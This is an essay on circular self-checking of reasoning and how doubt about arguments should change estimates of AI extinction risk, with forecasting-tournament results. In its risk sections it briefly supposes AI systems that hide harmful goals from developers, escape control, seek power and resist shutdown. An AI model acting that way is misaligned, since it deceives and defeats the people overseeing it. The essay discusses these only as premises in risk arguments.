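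Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises that come from that source. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are probably all basic, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Some philosophers hope to answer the sceptic with *a priori* reasoning, which doesn't depend on experience. *Rationalist Responses to Skepticism* argues that they have to reason in a circle like everyone else when the sceptic doubts a priori reasoning itself.

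### Logical and epistemic circularity

An argument is *logically circular* if its conclusion is also one of its premises. "People reason well, so people reason well" is valid, but it gives nobody a reason to believe the conclusion. *Epistemic circularity* means relying on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. The conclusion need not appear among the premises, so an epistemically circular argument can look like ordinary science.

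The evolutionary argument against reason depended on the premise that false beliefs can serve survival as well as true ones. Machuca sets beside it an example with the opposite premise, that creatures whose beliefs are mostly true survive better than creatures whose beliefs aren't. Natural selection shaped the ways people form beliefs, so, on this argument, we are justified in believing that those ways are reliable. Their reliability is not itself a premise. But like the argument against reason, this one relies on human faculties for both its premises and its inference, and someone who seriously doubted those faculties would have no reason to accept either.

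Alston nevertheless thinks that such an argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose someone collects a large sample of perceptual beliefs, checks each one by looking again, and finds that 97% are true. She could never begin if she had to show that perception was reliable before trusting any of these checks. On Alston's view, she is justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her if she seems to see one and has no particular reason to distrust the experience. She can therefore be justified in accepting the result of each check without having any view about perception in general, and these results can then support the conclusion that perception is reliable.

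One might demand that a person who bases a belief on an experience also have a justified belief that such experiences are generally accurate. Alston replies that the same demand would then apply to the combination of the experience and this further belief, and so on without end. The demand has to stop somewhere, so he sees no reason not to stop it at the start. Machuca objects that this stopping point is arbitrary, and that avoiding a regress doesn't show that the beliefs at the stopping point are justified.

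Alston admits that his argument can't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, since she would reject the premises. He also thinks nobody can have what he calls *full reflective justification*, which requires a person to defend by argument every premise she uses. Eventually she has to explain why seeming to see a tree justifies believing that a tree is there. Part of the explanation is that perception is reliable, but that is what she set out to show, so her argument becomes logically circular.

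A more worrying problem is that a fortune-teller could use the same defence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes a 1993 book in which Alston concedes that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, one can use its record to show that it is. This kind of argument doesn't help someone tell which sources to trust.

### The gauge with a perfect record

In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the best-known example of a worthless self-check. Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows, although she has no evidence that it works. One morning it reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and records that the gauge was right. The next day it reads "¼", and she records another success in the same way. After ten days she has recorded ten successes out of ten, and she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

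This is bootstrapping again, as with the pilot who counted up her own fuel calculations. Roxanne's beliefs about the tank came from the gauge, so she could have filled in all ten successes in advance. If she started out thinking there was an even chance that the gauge worked, she should still think so, because she would have recorded ten successes whether it worked or not.

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum shows that the problem arises even without generalizing from ten cases. In his example, Roxanne already knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, so she can read it once, record a success, and deduce that it is always right.

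According to Titelbaum, Roxanne is conducting a *no-lose investigation*. Before she begins, she has no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. She knows that she won't find evidence against it and that, if it is reliable, she will end up with justification for believing so. He thinks that no correct theory of justification allows this, except in a few odd cases, such as when people are about to lose some of their memories.

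In another of his examples, a king hears an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests truthfully, or to make up convincing ones if he has had none. Even if every story the jester tells is true, the king learns nothing about the rumour, because he would have heard similar stories if it were false.

### What a real check needs

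A check is useful only if it could have counted against the source. If Roxanne lowers a dipstick into the tank, she might find the tank half empty when the gauge reads "full". Suppose that a working gauge always matches the dipstick and a broken one matches it by luck one time in five. If she starts out 50% confident that the gauge works, one match should raise her confidence to about 83%, and a second to about 96%. A mismatch would mean that the gauge or the dipstick was wrong. But if someone had marked the dipstick by copying the gauge, she would learn very little from a match.

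A person can also check her own reasoning. Suppose she multiplies 47 by 36 and wrongly remembers 7 × 6 as 44. She works out that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 284, which makes 1,694. If she repeats the calculation in the same way, she will probably get 1,694 again. If she instead takes 50 × 36, which is 1,800, and subtracts 3 × 36, which is 108, she gets 1,692. The answers differ, so she has learned, using only her own arithmetic, that at least one of them is wrong. The second method reveals the mistake because it doesn't use 7 × 6. It would not have helped if she had copied the problem down wrongly, since both methods would have started from the wrong numbers.

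People can check much of their judgement piece by piece in this way. Alston suggests that we may be able to set aside any single assumption and defend it by relying on others, although we can't do this for all our assumptions at once.

People may be able to partly test even a whole faculty, such as eyesight. Roxanne would have reason to suspect her gauge if it still read "full" after a 300-mile drive. (Titelbaum rules this out by having her brother drive the car or add fuel every day.) The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point about eyesight, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If human vision went wrong at random, people would end up with many contradictory beliefs, and they would notice. What people see mostly fits together, which is some evidence that vision works. But vision that was wrong in a consistent way would fit together just as well. By checking themselves,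 people can catch errors that conflict with their other beliefs, but they miss errors that affect all their ways of checking.

### Circles that may do no harm

The philosopher Michael Bergmann thinks that whether circular reasoning is harmful depends on whether the person already has doubts. In his example, as Machuca reports it, a sceptical argument has persuaded Tom that his senses may well be unreliable, so an argument for their reliability that uses his senses can't restore his confidence. Becky trusts her senses, has no reason not to, and only wonders how she came to believe that they are reliable. Bergmann sees no reason for her to start doubting that belief if she finds that she formed it by using her senses.

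Bergmann adds that most philosophers must accept some circles of this kind, because they hold that people can be justified in some beliefs without inferring them from others. Anyone who can be justified in believing that there is a tree in front of her without first defending perception can build a track record from such beliefs. He thinks denying that any beliefs are justified without inference leads to the conclusion that nobody is justified in believing anything.

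His distinction explains why Tom's argument is useless, but not why Roxanne's ten days of notes on the gauge are useless too. She has no doubts about the gauge and no evidence against it, so she seems to be in Becky's position. Machuca also thinks that someone like Becky might well start to worry once she noticed that her argument was circular. He notes that Andrew Moon, who defends some circular arguments, admits that he feels uncomfortable using his memory to believe that his memory is reliable.

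Even if Bergmann is right, his view does not help someone who has positive evidence that her judgement is poor. A person who has read that witnesses like her are often wrong is in Tom's position, and she needs a check that doesn't depend on her own recollection.

### Examining a mind with that same mind

In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about AI and rationality, recommends treating "Should I trust my brain?" much like any other question. He asks how well his brain works in practice, on which sorts of problems, and how it came to be the way it is. He answers that natural selection fitted human brains to life on the savanna and not to mathematics, but would quickly have eliminated any brain that was hopeless at learning from experience. He points out that he has to reach these answers with the brain he is examining, because he has nothing else to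 use. Even if he decided to trust a computer program instead, he would be relying on his own decision to trust it.

Yudkowsky does not accept every circular argument. His test is whether we can explain how the process that produced a belief would lead to true beliefs. Suppose a sheet of paper carries two claims, that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Someone who believed the paper could not explain how the writing came to match the atom. We can explain how brains come to match their surroundings, because they evolved to observe them. Yudkowsky also insists that no principle should be exempt from examination, and that a person who finds one of her principles faulty should change it and then look at everything again with the improved version.

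The usual reply is that a badly flawed reasoner could examine itself just as thoroughly and approve of what it found. Yudkowsky himself gives the example of beings who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions hardly ever come true. When asked why they keep reasoning like this, they reply that it has never worked before, which by their standards is a reason to expect it to work next time.

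Yudkowsky answers that human minds were not assembled at random, and that natural selection would have removed minds like these. He knows that this repeats the circular argument from evolution, but says he isn't trying to convince an imaginary philosopher who starts with no beliefs. The example of the imaginary beings therefore shows that a reasoner's approval of itself is weak evidence that it reasons well, but not that self-examination is pointless. Those beings count every failure of their method as evidence for it, so it can never fail its own test, whereas people's methods can. A gambler who believes that certain numbers are due can write down what comes up, find that those numbers are no more frequent than the others, and give up the belief.

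When people use their judgement to check itself, they also have to include new evidence, as another of Yudkowsky's examples suggests. Two people draw nine balls from an urn and get three red and six white. One assumes that each ball has the same unknown chance of being red, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. She should give the next ball a 4 in 11 chance of being red. The other assumes that the urn began with ten balls of each colour and that nobody puts the balls back, so he should give it a 7 in 11 chance. Both have used the rules of probability correctly, so neither would find a mistake by rechecking the calculation. But if they keep drawing and an eleventh red ball appears, the second person will know that his assumption was wrong.

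### Suspending judgement

Machuca is less hopeful and suggests that anyone who believes in evolution faces a dilemma. If she thinks false beliefs aid survival as much as true ones, her argument against human reason undermines itself. If she thinks true beliefs aid survival more, her argument for human reason is circular. If both faults disqualify an argument, neither one can establish whether human faculties are reliable, and suspending judgement seems to be the only rational response.

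He suspects that philosophers accept circular arguments mainly because they refuse to be sceptics, and he denies that people must choose the less objectionable of two objectionable views. His suspicion has some support. James van Cleve, for example, defends views that allow knowledge through epistemic circularity on the grounds that scepticism may be the only alternative.

But the two arguments aren't equally bad. If the conclusion of the argument against reason is true, nobody can be justified in accepting it on the basis of that argument, whereas people may well be justified in accepting the conclusion of the argument for reason if it is true. This difference isn't evidence that the second conclusion is true, so a person can still reasonably suspend judgement about human faculties as a whole. But doing so doesn't help her justify limited doubts, which depend on comparisons, such as that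 people are better at short sums than at long proofs. Someone who suspends judgement about all human reasoning equally has no grounds for such comparisons.

### What mathematics proves about systems that check themselves

Mathematicians have proved precise results about self-checking in *formal systems*, though not in people. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, stated so exactly that a computer can check every step. Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

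In his second incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system can, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. A system's proof of its own consistency would therefore give no reason to trust it. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid made a similar point when he compared using reason to defend reason to asking a man whether he is honest. Mathematicians can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using stronger axioms, such as those of standard set theory, but then one can ask whether those axioms are consistent.

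Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955, about what follows if a formal system can prove that its own proof of a particular statement would be correct. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose that Peano arithmetic could prove the sentence "If Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true." Löb's theorem implies that it could then prove the conjecture itself. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and is equivalent to "If Peano arithmetic proves S, then Goldbach's conjecture is true."

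1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves S. It can verify that proof, so it also proves "Peano arithmetic proves S". From these two results it can derive Goldbach's conjecture.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out the reasoning in step 1. So it proves "If Peano arithmetic proves S, then it proves Goldbach's conjecture."
3. Combining this with the guarantee, it proves "If Peano arithmetic proves S, then Goldbach's conjecture is true."
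4. That is equivalent to S, so Peano arithmetic has now proved S. By step 1, it also proves Goldbach's conjecture.

So the system can prove the guarantee only for statements it can prove anyway. If the conjecture is "0 = 1", the guarantee means that the system never proves 0 = 1, that is, that it is consistent. A consistent system doesn't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove this guarantee either, which is Gödel's theorem again.

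A reasoner that deals in probabilities can trust itself to some extent. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats these probabilities as prices for bets on the statements, while a separate process keeps supplying proved theorems. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader using a strategy that can be computed reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

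Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such an algorithm comes to trust its later probabilities. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. If it set its prices without regard to the later prices it expected, a trader could exploit the difference repeatedly. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the algorithm treats its later probabilities as good guides without proving them right.

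The result describes only what happens in the long run, without specifying how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use in practice. Self-trust also doesn't depend on the axioms being true. If the process supplied theorems from a consistent set of axioms that included false ones, the algorithm would come to believe the false axioms and would still trust its later self.

None of these theorems shows that people are unreliable. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but nobody has ever found a false theorem in it and very few mathematicians expect to. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the false axiom that it is inconsistent produces another consistent system. Gödel's theorem applies to both systems, so a system's inability to prove its own consistency doesn't indicate whether its theorems are true. People's beliefs also don't all follow from a fixed list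 of axioms. Most people hold some beliefs that contradict each other, but they don't go on to believe every statement. Finding out how often people are right about a class of questions requires comparing their answers with the facts.

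## What doubts about human reasoning do to estimates of AI risk

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against the facts, since it hasn't happened and nobody would be left to record it. But we can still estimate how likely it is that the reasoning behind a forecast is wrong, and adjust the forecast accordingly. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to do this for catastrophic risks in general. Its main example is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth.

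When scientists report the probability of a catastrophe, they really report how probable it is if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The formula that Roush and colleagues applied to Hume's doubter then becomes:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | not A) is the *fallback probability*, the probability one would give the catastrophe if this particular argument turned out to be unsound.

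Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a one in a billion chance of happening. The argument looks solid, so a reader thinks there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million. Adding the risk if the argument is sound brings her total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report's argument is flawed.

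The formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone argues that AI has an 80% chance of causing human extinction. A reader who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 5%, arrives at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 42.5%.

Ord and colleagues point out that doubting an argument can raise or lower a risk estimate. The result depends on the fallback, which is the probability we would assign if the argument were unsound. Almost any fallback is higher than one in a billion and lower than a near-certainty, so doubt usually moves extreme estimates towards the middle. A moderate estimate could be too high or too low, as it could for Hume's doubter. If an argument for a 10% risk has a one in four chance of being unsound, the revised estimate is 8.75% with a fallback of 5% and 12.5% with a fallback of 20%.

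Doubt therefore lowers a high estimate much less than people sometimes suppose. The reader who gave the 80% argument an even chance of being sound can't get below 40%, whatever fallback she chooses. To get below 1%, she would have to give the argument less than a 1 in 80 chance of being sound, even with a fallback of zero. Someone who wants to dismiss the risk has to say that the arguments for a high risk are almost certainly wrong, not just that they might be.

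### Choosing the fallback

When an argument concludes that the risk is low, most of the disagreement is about the fallback, the risk people would estimate if the argument were unsound. The table compares the argument for an 80% risk with one that the reader considers 90% likely to be sound and that puts the risk at 0.01%.

| Fallback probability | Result for the 80% argument | Result for the 0.01% argument |
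|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40.05% | 0.019% |
| 5% | 42.5% | 0.51% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.0% |

Two people who agree that the reassuring argument is probably right can still give estimates of AI risk that differ by a factor of a hundred, because they disagree about how high the risk is if the argument is wrong.

For a lottery ticket, a low estimate is easy to defend even if the original calculation is wrong. Someone who calculates a 1 in 100 million chance of winning may have misread the rules, but she knows that lottery tickets almost never win under any rules. It is much less clear what estimate to fall back on for AI. The fact that no technology has ever driven humanity extinct could be a starting point, but no earlier technology could reason or make plans. The fallback also depends on which argument has failed. Even if the argument that AI systems will seek power is unsound, people could still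 use AI to make weapons. An argument can also be unsound because its author overlooked a danger.

The other number to choose is the chance that the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues use retractions as a rough guide. Researchers had estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious error must be higher, since many flawed papers never need retracting. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly in rounding and copying.

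They also divide soundness into parts. An estimate of the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth needs an adequate theory of gravity, a model that includes the right bodies, and correct arithmetic, and one can multiply the chances that each is in order. The theory of gravity has passed centuries of tests. Arguments about extinction by AI contain little arithmetic and depend mostly on untested claims about what trained systems will want and how governments will respond. If someone gives the theory a 70% chance of being adequate and the model a 60% chance given the theory, the chance that both are adequate is 42%, even before she accounts for possible errors in the calculations.

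A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If two arguments for the one-in-a-billion figure each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the reader's total drops to about two in a billion. But it is hard to know whether flaws are unrelated. Lord Kelvin used several calculations to argue that the Earth was less than 40 million years old, when it is actually about 4.5 billion. The calculations looked independent, but nobody at the time knew about radioactivity or nuclear fusion.

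In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. Anyone who follows the advice to allow for error is therefore guessing. Ord and colleagues agree that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, and that people are very unlikely to find accurate values for these probabilities. But they argue that rough values are enough to show that a figure of one in a billion can't be taken literally. Rough values are much less help in deciding whether the risk from AI is 0.5% or 5%.

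### Biases that run both ways

Psychology might help if it showed that people generally exaggerate such risks, or generally play them down. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviewed the psychological evidence to help people who estimate the chance of global catastrophe. He is well known for warning that AI may kill everyone, but some of the biases he describes would make people worry too much.

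People tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one study, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which in fact killed about 16 times as many. Journalists often mention the *Terminator* films when they write about AI, so a robot uprising comes to mind easily, and this could inflate estimates of AI risk. But nobody has lived through human extinction, and Yudkowsky thinks people may underestimate the risk of it for that reason, much as people who live on flood plains tend to plan for nothing worse than the worst flood they have seen.

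Liking a technology has a similar effect. People judged the risks of a technology such as nuclear power to be smaller after experimenters gave them information that made its benefits seem larger, although the information did not concern its risks. Yudkowsky says he once worried about biotechnology and nanotechnology but not at all about AI, from which he expected the greatest benefits. Presumably someone who dislikes AI companies could make the opposite mistake and overestimate the risks of AI.

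Overconfidence affects anyone who gives an extreme answer. In a 1977 experiment, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert says "a million to one" without data or a well-confirmed model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1, though he says this isn't an exact conversion.

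I would be cautious about using even this rough conversion for catastrophes. The participants chose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. An expert who dismisses one strange disaster after another will usually be right, however poor the reasoning, because most such disasters don't happen. Overconfidence is a good reason to distrust the million-to-one figure, but the right replacement again depends on the fallback, which here is how often events of that kind occur.

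Yudkowsky also assured readers that the experiments he cited were robust. Later replications supported some of this research but cast doubt on his claim that almost any irrelevant information can distort a judgement.

His most useful warning is that people who learn about overconfidence will easily notice it in their opponents, and if they look for it only there, they will become slower to change their minds. In a study of political arguments, students who knew more about politics judged the arguments with more bias, apparently because they were better at finding objections to the ones they disliked. Biases can raise or lower an estimate, so a list of them doesn't show which way to correct it. The list is more useful for finding particular mistakes, such as a scenario with too many details.

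### Multiplying many steps

A story with more details often sounds more convincing, although each detail makes it less probable. In the early 1980s, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then break off relations. Another group estimated the probability of the break alone and gave a lower figure. Critics often make a similar complaint about arguments for AI risk. For AI to cause a catastrophe, people have to build very capable systems, the systems have to have harmful goals and escape control, and nobody must stop them in time. A reader may find the whole story plausible without noticing how many things have to happen.

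One remedy is to estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply the results. Bates uses such conditional probabilities in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and gets about a 1.6% chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks).

The usual reply is that this method tends to give answers that are too low. Each figure after the first has to be the chance of that step *given that all the earlier ones have happened*, which is hard to imagine. Suppose a person considers five steps separately and gives each 60%. The product is about 8%. But if systems had already turned out to want harmful things and to hide them from their developers, this would be strong evidence that the developers' methods were failing, which would make the later steps more likely. If she raises the last four figures to 75%, 80%, 85% and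 90%, the product is about 28%. She may also have left out other routes to the same result, whose probabilities she would need to add.

The result also depends on which outcome one divides into steps. Someone could list five things that all have to go right for humanity to survive powerful AI, give each a 60% chance, and conclude that the risk is 92%. Yudkowsky warns about reassurances that people are safe because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could be fatal. He describes human extinction as a *disjunctive* event, one that can happen in several ways, and people tend to underestimate the probability of such events. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 52%, which is higher than most people would guess.

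Both sides can therefore make the mistake they see in the other. It helps to do the calculation twice, once from the steps that lead to disaster and once from the steps that lead to safety. The two probabilities have to add up to 100%, and if they don't, at least some of the figures are wrong. A mismatch shows that a person's estimates conflict, as with the two ways of multiplying 47 by 36, but not which ones she should change.

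### Explaining a belief by its motive

Some critics focus on who makes the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the cause. They add that forecasters overlap a good deal with members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has many members who worry about extinction.

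People also don't look equally hard for arguments on both sides. Suppose fifty researchers spend their careers looking for ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and five look for reasons it won't. A newcomer will find many more arguments for danger, even if there are equally good arguments to find on both sides. She should give little weight to the number of arguments, though any one of them may be sound.

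But the same kind of explanation applies to people who aren't worried. Companies that sell AI have money to spend on arguments that it is safe, and their employees have motives to believe them. Yudkowsky notes that the prospect of extinction is so unpleasant that people may look harder for arguments against it than for arguments that it is likely. A single motive can even support opposite conclusions. An employee with shares in an AI company may play down the danger to avoid regulation, or talk it up to make the product sound powerful.

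These explanations don't necessarily cancel out, because one pressure may be much stronger than the other, and nobody has measured them well enough to say. It is also hard to tell whether joining a worried community makes people worried or people examine the evidence, become worried and then join. Either would produce a community in which nearly everyone worries, but only the first is a reason to think the worry is mistaken.

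Yudkowsky advises finding the factual errors first. A reader might call a novel about an asteroid hitting the Earth gloomy and immature, but criticising novels can't tell us how often asteroids hit the Earth. This advice is good when there is an argument to examine. If a man who sells smoke alarms says the kitchen is on fire, we should go and look. But if he says he has a feeling that the house will burn down within ten years, we have nothing to check, so his interest in selling alarms matters a lot when we decide whether to believe him.

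Many estimates of AI risk are closer to the second case. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the forecasters in the 2022 tournament explained their numbers with speculation rather than quantitative models, especially when predicting what would happen after people built powerful AI. If someone offers only a number, whether 0.01% or 50%, her motives and background are part of the evidence about how much weight to give it.

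### Whether governments can use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument that applies whether forecasts of AI risk are too high or too low. They hold that a democratic government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts open AI models must therefore justify this to those who lose by it, and a good forecaster's estimate of 10% is not a justification. They think forecasts of extinction are unsuitable for justifying such restrictions, although they see a role for forecasts about AI's capabilities and economic effects.

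*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to the complaint that probabilities for AI risk lack an objective basis. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but somebody had to decide whether to launch. When doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with experts' rough and contested judgements.

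The comparison is helpful, but the engineers knew far more about their rocket than anyone knows about future AI. They had seen signs of trouble on earlier flights and understood how cold affects rubber seals. Their warning also gave a reason that officials could check, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is a sensible way to avoid relying on a particular estimate. But as a reader commented, one might equally ask that policies still look good if the risk is high. Suppose a restriction's benefits outweigh its drawbacks only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. A government that weighs the two to decide whether to adopt it is still making an assumption about whether the risk is above 1%.

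*Big Bang, Low Bar* also considers Pascal's mugging, the worry that if even a tiny chance of an enormous disaster is enough to stop a project, anyone could block any project by inventing a terrible enough outcome. It replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny, but this reply relies on the estimates that the critics distrust. A better reply might be that, if the arguments for danger imply a high risk, a person who gives them even a one in ten chance of being sound still ends up with a risk of several per cent.

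*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical estimates on more practical grounds. People who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, but they make them in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also make it easier to follow how opinion changes. On Metaculus, the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 stood at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, and rose to 70% overnight on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was a useful warning, but it could be checked within weeks, and no forecast of extinction will have a record like this.

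An example in the same essay unintentionally shows another advantage of numbers. One person puts the risk from AI at one in a million. He thinks there is a 1% chance of a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, and he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so his current estimate should be at least ten times higher. If he had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "worrying", nobody could have noticed the contradiction.

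Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about false precision is stronger. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her outlook on AI as optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist if their estimate was around a thousandth of that. A number without an explanation can make people think they agree when they don't.

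### Which way forecasts have been wrong

Records of past forecasts can at least show whether people have tended to expect too much or too little of AI. The most thorough test so far comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the median extinction estimates of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts). In total, 169 people took part from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

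Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, over four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. If each group had treated the other as equally competent, conciliationism would have required them to move closer together.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened and shows that both groups underestimated AI progress. This table gives the average probability each group assigned to the results that AI systems achieved.

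| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of contest problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four surprises probably had much the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent surprises would be. The experts did better, but this may be partly because they expected faster progress in general. On climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress, the experts did worse. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

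Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily outperformed educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. Many questions were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so combining forecasts has some value even when the individual ones are poor.

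Later surveys suggest that experts still expect too little of AI. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in late 2025 how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was probably underestimating progress by a wide margin.

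A reader who commented on the survey pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15. A system that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in six by luck. This result is therefore weaker than it looks, though it fits the earlier pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* also fits that pattern. It reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months before spring 2026.

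Some forecasts have been too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real software problems. The best score was 72% when people made their forecasts, and many expected it to reach about 90% by the end of 2025, but it reached only about 80%. The article expresses doubt that faulty problems had held the scores down. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged the quality of the benchmark more than the progress of AI.

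On the whole, the records support raising forecasts of AI progress, at least for benchmark scores. They are less clear about practical effects, because an AI system can pass a test long before it changes how people work.

### Why progress is a poor guide to extinction

People who were right about AI progress are not necessarily right about extinction. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* suggests that a community which keeps getting the pace of AI right probably understands what drives it, and that we should be wary of someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI and still calls it hype. That seems fair for hype, which is a claim about what AI can do.

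Predicting extinction is different from predicting benchmark scores. A person who got every score right might still have no idea whether capable systems would turn against people, or whether governments would act in time. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an expert election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. His record on elections would not be a reason to believe him.

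The tournament's results agree with this. The Forecasting Research Institute found that all correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were close to zero and not statistically significant. So the results so far support neither the 3% nor the 0.38%.

Waiting won't do much to settle which estimate is better either. If AI hasn't wiped out humanity by 2100, someone who put the risk at 3% will have given that outcome a 97% chance, and someone who put it at 0.38% will have given it a 99.62% chance. The outcome would favour the second estimate by a factor of only 1.03.

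Mistakes about AI progress have some effect on estimates of extinction risk, and part of that effect can be calculated. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought powerful AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it did. Ignoring other routes to extinction, she put the risk at 1%. If she now becomes certain that powerful AI will arrive by then, her estimate rises to 2%. It can't go higher unless she also changes her mind about what such an AI would do, and people disagree about whether anyone can predict that. Faster progress might be a reason to think powerful AI is more likely to cause extinction, because people would have less time to prepare, but no benchmark score shows how much more likely.

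## Whether people can predict an AI they could not understand

Many of the people who worry most about AI expect a *superintelligence*, a system far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, and say humans couldn't understand it. They also predict it would gather resources, resist being switched off and perhaps kill everyone. Critics object that if nobody can understand such a system, nobody has grounds for saying what it would do.

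This objection is an undercutting defeater. It shows that people who expect a superintelligence to be deadly may have no good reason to, but not that a superintelligence would be harmless. Its strength depends on what people can't understand about a superintelligence. The claim that nobody can know anything about one defeats itself, because anyone who makes it is claiming to know something about one. The narrower claim that nobody can foresee its plans in detail avoids this problem, but it leaves room for other predictions.

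### Vinge's wall and Yampolskiy's proof

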